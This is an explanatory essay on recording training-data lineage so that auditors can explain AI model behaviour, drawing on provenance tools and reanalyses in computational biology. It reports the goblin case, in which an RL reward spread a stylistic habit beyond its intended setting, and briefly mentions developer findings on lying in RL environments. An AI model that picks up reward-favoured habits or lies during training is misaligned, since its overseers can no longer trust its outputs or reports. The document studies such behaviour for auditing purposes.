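# Training data lineage for auditing why AI models behave as they do

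## What a lineage record contains and what an auditor needs from it

Training data lineage is the record of which data went into an AI model, how people and programs transformed that data, in what order training used it, and how the developer tested the model. Developers keep such records to run their own projects. Internal and external auditors want them to find out why a model behaves as it does. Computational biologists have kept comparable records of their analyses for about two decades, and several of the terms come from their field.

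The lineage record has to be separate from the model. A language model stores what it has learned as numbers, called parameters or weights, which do not link back to the training data by default, according to *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). A developer also cannot recover the history later by repeating the training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a model came about.

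### An example: goblins in ChatGPT

From November 2025, users and staff of OpenAI noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's own investigation into the cause, in which nearly every step depended on a different stored record.

OpenAI staff counted words in ChatGPT's responses to check whether its language had changed. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. Such a count requires stored responses, each labelled with the model version that wrote it. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the responses down by the personality setting that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins at nearly eighty times the rate of all other responses.

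The Nerdy setting's standing instructions asked for playful language, which might have fully explained the creature words. So OpenAI checked its records of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Codex, the company's coding agent, helped compare rollouts (recorded attempts) that contained the creature words with rollouts on the same task that did not. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the rollouts with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison requires records of the rollouts, the tasks and the separate scores. A log of only each attempt's total score would not have shown which score was rewarding the creature words.

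Records showed that mention rates rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggested that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting. A search of the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 then found many examples containing the words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

### Provenance, lineage and the recipe

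*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities (things), activities and people involved in producing something, which a reader can use to judge how far to trust it. An agent is anyone, or any software, responsible for an activity. For an AI model, the entities include datasets and the activities include training runs.

Lineage is the part of provenance that links each item to the items it came from. *Enabling precision medicine via standard communication of HTS provenance, analysis, and results* (Alterovitz, Dean and colleagues, 2018), a paper on gene sequencing, pairs lineage with a "process audit", meaning the intermediate states, settings and sequence of steps that an independent reviewer can use to evaluate the work. The goblin inquiry used both kinds of information: the contents of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data (lineage)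 and the mention rates at successive points in training (process audit).

Any stored item in this history, such as a dataset, a script or a results file, is an artifact. Cesarano and Monperrus describe lineage as a graph with artifacts as its nodes and transformations as the links between them. Auditors use a hash to confirm that the dataset on disk is the one in the graph. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes. It gives less assurance for a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training, because it identifies the file but does not show how the file was produced. Rerunning the training yields different weights, so auditors cannot verify the process by repeating it and comparing hashes.

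*Sharing interoperable workflow provenance* (Khan, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prospective provenance, which records the intended steps and their order, from retrospective provenance, which records in detail what ran and in what computing environment. It also tracks changes to the plan from one version to the next.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a training run can differ from its recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that starts with pretraining on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by a shorter "midtraining" stage on selected data. Pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about nine and a half days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, with restarts after crashes. That run covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, but an auditor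 with only the recipe could easily suppose that the model had been trained on every document in the mix. Midtraining consisted of two parallel runs, whose results the team merged.

### How a frontier model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model does not yet answer questions. If someone asks it for the capital of Italy, it may well reply with more quiz questions because, as *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains, one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

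Fine-tuning turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains it on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Preference training, which counts here as part of fine-tuning, uses pairs of responses with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older method in which a separate model learns to predict people's preferences, and RL then trains the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. Much of the training material in this method is generated during training and is lost unless someone saves it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs themselves and generates no new responses during the run, so the training material is complete beforehand and keeping one file preserves it.

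The same holds for the RL that usually comes last, in which the model works on tasks such as mathematics or programming. A grader, either a program or another model, scores each attempt. Many graders check only an outcome, such as whether code passes its tests.

Throughout training, developers evaluate checkpoints and sometimes variants they never intend to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A product name is a poor identifier, since Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards. An investigator with a complaint about one of them needs to know which configuration produced the response. The record should also include the release decision. Cesarano and Monperrus want safety thresholds and promotion criteria in the lineage graph, because a different threshold can lead to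 the release of a different checkpoint even if the training data stays the same.

An odd behaviour can enter at any of these stages. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in RL, and a fault could arise in the same places.

### Following the graph

The table sets out a small invented graph with eight artifacts and two released models.

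| Artifact | Came from | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Web crawl | Public web pages | Crawling |
| 2. Pretraining mix | 1 | Filtering and removal of duplicates |
| 3. Base checkpoint | 2 | Pretraining |
| 4. Demonstration set | Human writers | Writing and review |
| 5. Fine-tuned checkpoint | 3 and 4 | Fine-tuning |
| 6. Scored rollouts | 5 | Attempts at tasks, with a grader's scores |
| 7. Model A | 5 and 6 | RL |
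| 8. Model B | 3 and 6 | Fine-tuning on selected rollouts |

Suppose Model A repeats a false claim, and an investigator wants to know whether the claim could have come from the web. The investigator can trace Model A back to the fine-tuned checkpoint, then to the base checkpoint, the pretraining mix and the web crawl, and search the crawl for the claim. They also have to search the mix, because the filter may have removed a page containing the claim.

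Suppose the demonstration set is faulty. It shaped the fine-tuned checkpoint, which produced the rollouts, and both fed into Model A. The rollouts also went into Model B. Nobody trained Model B on the demonstration set, so a search of its training files would not find the set, but the fault may still have reached Model B through the rollouts. OpenAI describes this kind of loop in the goblin case, where one model's rollouts became fine-tuning data. A real graph would be far larger and would include the grader, the training code and the evaluation results.

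Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a lineage graph for *Tracing the Roots*. Starting from 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets, they had AI agents read the accompanying papers, code repositories and blog posts, and arrived at 430 datasets joined by 971 links. In the graph, two training datasets had taken problems directly from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems for testing models. One included 79% of the set and the other 58%. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, drew on those two and so acquired 38% of the problems, although its makers had never added Omni-MATH itself. A high Omni-MATH score from a model trained on Caco-1.3M would therefore deserve suspicion. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot recover a source that a dataset's makers left out of their documentation.

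Without such a graph, the forward path is harder to rebuild. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. But Cesarano and Monperrus write that no software connected the dataset to its descendants, and that nobody could list them all.

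### Tracing, reanalysis and causal explanation

An auditor may have three separate kinds of question. Tracing covers what went in and what was done to it. Reanalysis covers whether someone can rerun the work, or reread its stored results, to check the conclusion. Causal explanation covers what made the model behave as it did. Some inquiries need only tracing, such as finding out which image generators descend from LAION-5B or whether Omni-MATH problems reached Caco-1.3M. An auditor would need a causal explanation to tell whether the leaked problems raised a particular model's score.

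Reanalysis can be cheap if it only involves rereading rollouts, as OpenAI did, which takes storage and some time. Retraining a model can be very expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a small model by frontier standards, took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on pretraining and the related stages that produce the base model. An auditor who can start from a saved base checkpoint and rerun only the later stages avoids most of the cost, so intermediate checkpoints are worth keeping. The rerun will not produce the same weights, so the useful test is whether the behaviour returns.

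A complete trace of what was used and produced does not establish what caused the result. W3C's standard gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint and produced the painting, but we would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation requires a chain of use and production, but the chain is not sufficient, because some influence must also pass along it.

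It is very hard to tell which training data produced a particular behavior in a model. All 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text are ancestors of Olmo 3 Think and, equally, of each of its behaviors, so the lineage graph can only narrow the search to the data the model was given. It also cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a deployed system whose answers get worse during two weeks in which its operators re-indexed the document store, tightened a filter and edited the standing instructions. A perfect log would list all three changes but would not show which was responsible.

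The data responsible for a behaviour doesn't have to resemble it in any obvious way. OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also increased without those instructions. Training data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour, can narrow down which data to investigate. A removal test is a more direct check, because it retrains the model without the suspected data to see whether the behaviour goes away. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no comparison between a model trained with the Nerdy reward and an otherwise identical one trained without it, and the company says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training. I think the evidence is strong but circumstantial.

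### What makes an audit workable

An audit is workable if an outsider with limited time and access can answer the question asked and say how confident they are in the answer. The outsider did not train the model, so they cannot rely on memories of what happened. They might have a few weeks with selected files, and probably not the budget to repeat pretraining. The question may be narrow, and an audit can succeed without explaining the rest of the model. The claims "the reward favoured goblins in about three quarters of the datasets" and "the reward caused the habit" warrant different levels of confidence, and the investigator must be able to state the level for each.

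Frontier developers now publish far less than this. Anthropic describes the data behind Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and names deduplication and classification among its filtering methods. The same document gives findings from Anthropic's own review of training data, on matters such as lying in RL environments, but doesn't include the underlying files. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is similarly brief about sources. OpenAI's summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, which is tied to the EU's AI Act, sorts public datasets into kinds such as reference materials, source code and captioned images, and describes them as global in scope and multilingual. An outsider with all of these documents could not take the first step of the goblin inquiry. An outsider could go much further with Olmo 3, because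 the Allen Institute released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, along with the training logs.

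## How computational biologists record an analysis

A long series of programs turns raw data into a published table of gene activity, and a biologist can't tell from the table which programs were used or with what settings. An outsider examining a released AI model is in much the same position. Biologists now use software to record much of this information, but some of it still depends on what a researcher types in.

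### From sequence files to a results table

RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in a sample. A machine reads millions of short fragments of genetic material, and software estimates how many came from each gene. *Tximeta* (Love, Soneson and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an experiment on human macrophages, a type of immune cell. Some cells were untreated and others were exposed to interferon gamma, a signalling protein. An analyst might want a table of the genes whose activity differs between the two groups.

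The raw reads normally go to a public archive such as the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. The center also runs the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), which holds processed results and their descriptions. Submitters to the SRA have to give the organism, the origin of each sample, how the laboratory prepared it and the model of sequencing machine. GEO also asks for the processing steps and the version of the reference genome. The archives assign accession numbers, which are permanent identifiers that other researchers can cite. An archive can reject a form with an empty field, but it can't check whether a sample labeled "untreated" really contained untreated cells.

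The table below shows the rest of the analysis. Salmon, the counting program, matches each fragment against a reference list of known RNA sequences (transcripts).

| Step | What software records | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Depositing the reads | Accession numbers | Organism, sample, laboratory method, machine |
| Describing the samples | Nothing | A table giving each sample's cell line, replicate and condition |
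| Indexing the reference (Salmon) | A hash of the reference sequences | The reference file |
| Counting fragments (Salmon) | Settings, share of reads that matched, the reference's hash | Any settings that differ from the defaults |
| Importing the counts (tximeta) | Name and release of the reference, genome version, package versions | The sample table |
| Testing for differences | Little, unless the analyst keeps the script | Which groups to compare, which samples to leave out |

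If the analyst swaps two conditions in the sample table, the results will be wrong even though every later software record is accurate. Tximeta records the versions of the packages that imported the counts, but it doesn't track the statistical tests that come last, so the analyst's own script may be the only record of which samples they dropped.

### Workflow managers and containers

An analyst can run the steps of an analysis by typing commands one at a time and keeping notes. Even a notebook that contains the code can mislead readers, who will assume that its cells ran from top to bottom, when beginners often run them out of order (Keefe, Dillon and colleagues, 2023, *Facilitating bioinformatics reproducibility with QIIME 2 Provenance Replay*).

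A workflow manager is software that runs the steps of an analysis in order and can record what each step read and wrote. *Design and Application of Provenance within Distributed Workflow Management Systems* (Ellerm, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300 exist. Galaxy is for scientists who don't program, and its tools run from a web page. Snakemake and Nextflow users write the steps in a text file. The Common Workflow Language (CWL) is a standard format for such files, so that several managers can run the same one.

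The workflow manager Nextflow could link every task to its files, but it usually discarded the links when the run finished, as Di Tommaso explained in *Nextflow Feature Highlights* (2025). Di Tommaso is a co-founder of Seqera, the company that develops Nextflow. Users could save the links with an add-on called nf-prov, but it wrote separate reports that were hard to search together. Since version 25.04, released in 2025, Nextflow has been able to store the lineage itself.

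Seqera's *Getting started with data lineage* demonstrates Nextflow's lineage feature on a small gene-expression pipeline with four tasks: indexing the reference, checking the quality of the reads, counting, and writing a summary report. Starting from the report, a user can open the record of the task that wrote it to read the exact commands, then follow its inputs back to the counting and quality tasks. A record for the whole run lists the code repository, the exact version of the code and the parameters. Nextflow can also compare two records. In the demonstration, the user adds a comment to the reporting script and resumes the run. Nextflow writes the report again, and the comparison shows the edited line.

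The feature has gaps that matter to an auditor. Users have to switch it on, and Seqera still labels it experimental. Nextflow doesn't record failed or aborted tasks, so if a task succeeds on the third attempt, only that attempt appears. In Seqera's example, the summary report is in two folders, with the same size but different checksums. If the two files are identical, Nextflow can't have computed the checksums from their contents. The checksums probably differ because Nextflow's standard setting uses a file's location, size and modification time, which is much quicker than reading a large file. An auditor couldn't use such a checksum to confirm that a copy elsewhere has the same contents.

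According to Seqera's 2026 release notes, *Nextflow 26.03.1-edge* and *v26.05.0 edge*, a run's record now includes details from Seqera's platform, and a task's record includes the code module it came from. Seqera's *Data lineage* describes how the platform shows who launched each run and lets staff search the runs they have permission to view. Storage and notification costs rise with the number of runs. If an administrator moves to a new storage location without first copying the old records, the platform can no longer reach them.

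Some pipeline steps are now calls to a language model. Seqera's *Agents* describes a preview feature in version 26.10 that runs these calls as ordinary tasks and records the same lineage for them as for other tasks. Users can search for every call to a given model. But a provider may change the model behind a name, so the name identifies what ran less exactly than a code version does.

A version number doesn't help much if nobody can install that version anymore. Containers package a program with the libraries it needs, so that another machine can run the same software later. Docker and Singularity are two widely used container systems. Khan and colleagues compare containers with snapshots of an entire computer, which are easier for the researcher but can take up from a few gigabytes to many terabytes. Seqera's example run didn't use a container. Its record points to a folder of software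 on one machine, and an outsider would have to rebuild that folder from the pipeline's code.

### A shared format for the history

Workflow managers keep their histories in different formats. W3C's PROV model gives them a common vocabulary of entities, activities and agents. In the macrophage analysis, the reads, the reference index and the counts are entities, a run of Salmon is an activity, and the analyst is an agent. PROV's "used" relation links the run to the reads and the index, and its "wasGeneratedBy" relation links the counts to the run.

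PROV does not specify how finely to divide an analysis into activities. One group might record a whole pipeline as a single activity while another records every program call. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2024) gives such differences as one reason why the various extensions of PROV did not work together. Typically, only one workflow manager supported each extension.

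Khan and colleagues designed CWLProv to record runs of workflows written in the Common Workflow Language (CWL). After a run, it produces a folder containing the inputs, the outputs, the workflow file and a PROV record. Its levels of detail range from 0, which has only the workflow definition, to 3, which adds notes specific to the field of research. The reference program for CWL, cwltool, writes level 2, which includes every task and all the intermediate data. In 2024, cwltool was still the only program that supported the format. Leo and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail put other developers off, since some workflow managers work out the list of tasks only during the run.

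Several of the same people then helped to develop Workflow Run RO-Crate, which demands less. An RO-Crate is a folder with one metadata file that describes everything in it, in a form that both people and programs can read. Workflow Run RO-Crate has three levels:

- *Process Run Crate* covers programs that someone ran by hand. In one example, a user extracts the first ten lines of a file and then sorts them. The record connects the two commands because the output of the extraction is the input of the sorting.
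- *Workflow Run Crate* covers the run of a defined workflow as a whole, with its inputs and outputs, but leaves out the individual steps.
- *Provenance Run Crate* adds the steps, the intermediate files and the connections between them, so that a reader can find out which tool a given setting affected.

The working group's website, Workflow Run RO-Crate, now lists seven workflow managers that write these records. Galaxy writes the middle level of detail, and Nextflow writes the most detailed level through nf-prov. Galaxy's export helps people on public Galaxy servers, who can't directly access the database that holds the details of their runs.

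Leo and colleagues found that omitting the original file names from a record can make the recorded files unusable. They ran the same tumour-detection workflow on two workflow managers, cwltool and StreamFlow, and got nearly identical records. Both managers had renamed the input files after their hashes to avoid clashes. But the microscope images were in a format that pairs a main file with a folder of the same name, so the workflow couldn't use them under their new names. The record format now recommends including the original file names as well.

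Leo and colleagues also compared how much metadata CWLProv and RO-Crate store in a structured form that programs can query, using a list of 20 kinds based on a real bioinformatics workflow. The RO-Crate record covered 13 kinds, nine of them fully, while the CWLProv record covered eight, three of them fully. The team had made the RO-Crates by converting CWLProv folders, without observing any more of the run. RO-Crate covered more largely because the conversion copied details of the tools and the workflow from the CWL files, which both folders contain, into the structured metadata. Seven kinds were missing from the structured metadata in both formats, including the hardware, the software environment and the identity of the data. The last is a serious gap for anyone tracing lineage, although the CWL files partly fill it. The comparison was qualitative and was done by RO-Crate's own developers.

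Leo and colleagues were able to describe the training of a cancer-detection model, from preparing the images to testing the result, using only the lowest level of detail. They could not trace the images back to the patients' tissue samples because the public image collection did not include that history.

### Records for a regulator

A regulator has to see what was run and judge whether the method suits its purpose. BioCompute Objects record gene sequencing analyses so that regulators can do both. Each is a single structured text file, in a format that became an IEEE standard in 2020. Their original use was in submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Alterovitz and colleagues reported in 2018 that the project had already led to some submissions.

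The file has sections for its authors and version, the intended use, the steps in readable form, the instructions for running them, and the input and output files. An "error domain" section gives the acceptable level of error. It is used with a verification kit, such as a set of simulated reads with known mutations. A reviewer can run these reads through the pipeline to check that it finds the mutations. One published object describes a pipeline that lists mutations in tuberculosis bacteria, which researchers use to predict drug resistance.

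A BioCompute Object's section on settings lists only those that someone changed from the default. Khan and colleagues recommend saving the defaults too, because a new version of a program may have different ones. A BioCompute Object does contain version numbers, so a reviewer can look up the defaults if the old version is still available. It also describes a method in general, with one run's values as an example. An auditor who wants to know what happened in a particular run needs a record of that run, which Workflow Run RO-Crate provides.

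### QIIME 2: the history inside every file

All of these formats store the record beside the results, so researchers often leave it behind when they share a chart or table. QIIME 2, a platform first built for studying microbiomes (communities of microbes, such as those in the gut), stores the record in the result itself.

A microbiome analysis in QIIME 2 starts when the researcher imports raw sequences. Every command after that produces one or more results, each a zip file containing the data and a record of the steps that produced it. The file for a chart of the bacteria in each sample therefore records the inputs, settings and computing environment of every step back to the import. QIIME 2 gives each result a random identifier and never alters an existing result, so any change produces a new result with a new identifier.

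Provenance Replay, a tool built by Keefe and colleagues, turns this history back into code, even if the researcher kept no notes. It first uses hashes to check whether the file has changed since QIIME 2 created it. It then assembles the recorded steps into a graph and uses the graph to write a Python or command-line script that repeats them in order. It also lists the papers to cite for each tool. This takes a few seconds for a single result, and eight to ten minutes on a laptop for an analysis with 450 results.

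The history begins at the import, so the file won't show whether someone trimmed the reads in another program beforehand. The script also needs the original data, which researchers are responsible for making available. Keefe and colleagues suggest that a future version of QIIME 2 could fetch the data from the SRA. Each of the 450 results also holds its own copy of the early steps it shares with the others.

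### Tximeta: identifying a reference nobody wrote down

Tximeta is for researchers who have lost part of the history or never recorded it. Organisations such as Ensembl and GENCODE regularly publish new releases of the reference transcripts that Salmon needs. Another analyst who doesn't know which release was used may be unable to reproduce the counts, and comparing gene positions from different genome versions can produce false findings. Researchers commonly noted the release in a text file beside the data, if at all. Love and colleagues cite an examination of hundreds of published RNA-sequencing studies, most of which did not give the source and release of their reference.

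When Salmon indexes the reference, it joins all the sequences end to end and computes a hash of the result. It automatically copies this hash into the metadata of every sample it counts. Later, perhaps in another laboratory, tximeta reads the hash and looks it up in a table of hashes for known releases. In early 2020 the table covered human, mouse and fruit fly references, including Ensembl releases 76 to 99, with additions planned every six months. If tximeta finds a match, it reports the release, downloads the corresponding gene positions and attaches them to the counts. It also checks that all the samples used the same reference. After that, comparing the data with positions from another genome version produces an error.

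The hash can identify the sequences more exactly than a version name. In 2020, the sequences in RefSeq's latest human release could still change while the version label stayed the same, so Love and colleagues left that release out of the table.

The hash must match exactly. Adding a virus's sequences to a standard reference changes the hash, and so does listing the same transcripts in a different order, though the developers were considering a method that ignores order. An analyst who builds their own reference can publish it and create a small file that links it to its hash, as Love and colleagues did for the speckled killifish, but this again depends on someone making the effort. Researchers can also lose the hash by sharing only the table of counts, because Salmon stores the hash in a separate file in the same folder.

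Keefe and colleagues chose random identifiers for QIIME 2 because hashing large files takes too long. A random identifier is useful only while it stays attached to the file, whereas anyone with a copy of the sequences can recompute their hash. An AI developer could store the hash of each training dataset with the checkpoint. An outsider could then recognise an unmodified public dataset, but not one that the developer had filtered first.

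### What the choices cost

Automatic capture spares researchers tedious work and doesn't depend on their memory, but it records only what passes through the software. Autosubmit, a workflow manager for climate research, doesn't track inputs and outputs, so its users must enter them by hand to complete an RO-Crate. Capture is also harder when a run moves between organisations. Ellerm and colleagues compared four managers built for such runs and found that only AiiDA, which is specific to materials science and chemistry, kept rich records. They propose that each site write its own fragment of the record, with a task identifier that lets the coordinating software join the fragments.

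A record inside the file survives when someone copies or emails the file. But a QIIME 2 result only contains a record of what it was made from, not what was later made from it, so a researcher who discovers a faulty input would have to open every later file to find out which ones it affected. With a central store like Nextflow's, the researcher can search for the affected files, as long as the store still exists. A central store would have been far more useful after a discovery like the one in LAION-5B, where the task was to find every model trained on the data.

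Recording fine detail takes computing time and storage, and much of that detail may never help anyone. Alterovitz and colleagues complain that modern workflows produce large amounts of "fine-grained but useless trace records". Coarse records take less computing time and storage and are easier for developers to support, but a Workflow Run Crate that records a wrong output won't show which step went wrong.

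In *Provenance Information for Biomedical Data and Workflows*, Gierend, Krüger and colleagues (2024) looked for such difficulties in 66 studies from 2006 to 2022, mostly biomedical. PROV was the most common model, with 25 studies, followed by its predecessor, the Open Provenance Model, with 17. The reviewers counted 74 distinct challenges and classed 64 as technical, including 20 about missing or inconsistent metadata, 15 about the right level of detail, and 14 about performance. The other ten were organisational, such as the cost of new tools or researchers who didn't know the benefits. These counts may understate organisational problems, since people who build such systems are more likely to write about technical ones. For example, most of the RNA-sequencing studies that Love and colleagues cite didn't give the release of their reference, although this takes only one line of text.

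The review also found that few studies measured how complete their provenance records were. Most of the studies (52) reported successfully validating their system, usually on a use case from their own field. Gierend and colleagues found one that achieved complete provenance for the metadata of clinical studies, and another that produced a machine-readable history for every result file. The other studies gave no figure for how much of the history they had captured.

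## What happened when biological analyses were redone

Biologists have tried to redo each other's published analyses for about two decades, usually with poorer records than today's tools can produce, and the results have been mixed. One team reprocessed about 763,000 archived sequencing runs in six months, and another used public files to overturn a paper with 610 citations. But analysts who tried to repeat 18 studies of gene activity fully succeeded with only two, and most code notebooks that accompany biomedical papers stop with an error when someone else runs them.

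Redoing an analysis can mean running the same code on the same data or going back to the original data with a different method. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, call the first computational reproducibility. A rerun tests whether other people can follow the record, but it is a poor test of whether the conclusion is true, because faulty code will usually give the same wrong answer again.

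### Reprocessing whole archives

Laboratories process their reads with different programs and reference files, so their published tables of gene activity are hard to compare. The recount projects avoid this by running the raw reads from many studies through a single workflow. *ReCount* (Frazee, Langmead and Leek, 2011) covers 475 samples from 18 studies, and *recount workflow* (Collado-Torres, Nellore and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 70,000 human samples. *recount3* (Wilks, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes about 763,000 human and mouse runs, each of which is a set of reads with its own accession number.

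The reprocessing for recount3 began in October 2019 and covered 990 terabytes of compressed reads. Wilks and colleagues put the cost at about 3.7 cents per run at cloud prices, compared with 91 cents for their previous system. At that rate the whole collection would have cost roughly $28,000. The reads were already in archives, so the team did not depend on the original laboratories' software or recollections. Their workflow, Monorail, ran on a Texas supercomputer, on Amazon's cloud and on a cluster at Johns Hopkins University. It is available as a single container, so other researchers can process their own samples the same way and compare them with the public ones.

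Most of the computing goes into matching reads to positions in the genome, which does not require a list of known genes. Monorail saves the number of reads at each position, then adds these numbers up for each gene in a separate step that takes much less computing. When someone publishes a better list of genes, analysts can repeat only the second step.

Wilks and colleagues used the collection to retest two earlier findings. The first was that RNAs that do not code for proteins tend to be more tissue-specific than those that do, and this held in about twice as many runs. The second was that some stretches of the genome appeared to be active although no gene list included them. These stretches had substantially more reads than 99 sets of randomly chosen stretches of the same lengths. Both findings are broad patterns across thousands of samples, so their survival is weak evidence of whether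 a typical finding from one laboratory would hold up.

### The cancer microbiome

In March 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that nearly every type of cancer has a distinctive mix of microbes. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of sequences from tumours and normal tissue. TCGA was built mainly to study human genes, but sequencing machines also read the DNA of any microbes in a sample. Poore and colleagues compared the reads that had not matched the human genome with a database of microbial genomes and counted the matches for each genus. They then normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between sequencing centres, and trained classifiers to tell the cancers apart. They found a signature for 32 of 33 cancer types, and most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of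 Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the study was also key to the founding of a biotech company, Micronoma.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023) became suspicious because many classifiers relied on organisms nobody had reported in people. In one version of the data, the most important genus for recognising an adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. The critics could investigate because others had kept material from nearly every stage of the analysis.

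| Retained material | Who provided it | What Gihawi and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original reads | US National Cancer Institute | Counted the microbes again for three types of cancer |
| Raw counts for 1,993 genera in 17,625 samples | Poore and colleagues | Compared them with the new counts |
| Normalised counts | Poore and colleagues | Compared them with the raw counts |
| Top genera for each classifier | Poore and colleagues | Looked for implausible organisms |
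| Classifier code | Poore and colleagues | Ran it on data that contained no real signal |
| Description of the microbial database | Poore and colleagues | Rebuilt the parts covering two genera |

Gihawi and colleagues downloaded 1,255 samples from the bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer collections. They compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer, complete human genome and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer. They removed these and matched the rest against a database that included the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes. In the bladder samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* fell from 560,000 reads to 36. Of the original bladder counts of ten or more, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

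The critics then looked for the cause in a single bladder tumour, for which the 2020 table listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and the new count found one. They did not have the original database, but they knew that Poore and colleagues had downloaded its bacterial genomes in June 2016, so they gathered all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes that the public archive GenBank held as of that year. About 1.4 million pairs of reads from the tumour matched these genomes, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. Many bacterial genomes in public archives are unfinished drafts that include scraps of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Poore and colleagues had left the human genome out of their database, so human reads could match only those scraps. When the critics added the human genome, the *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

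Normalisation had introduced a separate error. None of the 79 adrenal tumours had any *Hepandensovirus* reads, but after normalisation 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore recognise most of the adrenal tumours from a value unrelated to any virus.

To test how much this mattered, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, so a classifier could learn nothing from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran Poore and colleagues' own code on the result. The classifiers typically caught 94% of the tumours of the right type (median sensitivity 0.94) and correctly excluded 90% of the others (median specificity 0.90). Fourteen of the 32 did at least as well as the published versions.

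Rerunning only the classifier code would therefore have seemed to confirm the paper. Gihawi and colleagues found the fault by comparing the tables from before and after normalisation, and they say they still don't know exactly what went wrong in between. Saved results from before and after a step can show that the step created a signal, even if nobody can explain how.

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that the normalisation program never had access to the cancer types. The team also showed that, within single sequencing centres, classifiers trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalised counts. But human reads had inflated the raw counts, so this comparison could not show that microbes were responsible. The team estimated that only about 1% of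 the genomes in its databases contained human DNA. It also repeated the work with newer methods, including those of its critics, and again reported cancer-specific microbes.

A contamination rate of 1% may be enough to cause many false matches. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the stray human fragments are mostly sequences repeated many times in the human genome. A bacterial genome with just one such fragment can therefore match tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads in a sample.

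Part of this dispute was about a database that the critics had never seen. Sepich-Poore and colleagues objected that nobody had tested the original databases for human DNA before calling them contaminated. The smaller one had been public for about four years. The main one was more than 1.3 terabytes, too large to post online, so the team had published a description of how it was built. A list of the genomes with a hash for each would have taken very little space, and the critics could have used it to rebuild the database exactly, as long as GenBank still had the same versions.

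*Nature*'s editors asked experts to review the criticisms and the reply, and retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. Rob Knight, who led the study, said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The later evidence is against those conclusions. Ge and colleagues extended the recount to 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 types of cancer, in a study published in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025, as The Microbiologist reported. Where they could compare their counts with the 2020 ones, half of the earlier values were at least 56 times too high. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and Clark, 2025) covered 8,908 different patients, from Genomics England's collection, and found that only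 colorectal tumours, of 22 cancer types, had clearly distinct microbial communities. Both teams include people who worked on the 2023 critique, but the British data are independent of TCGA.

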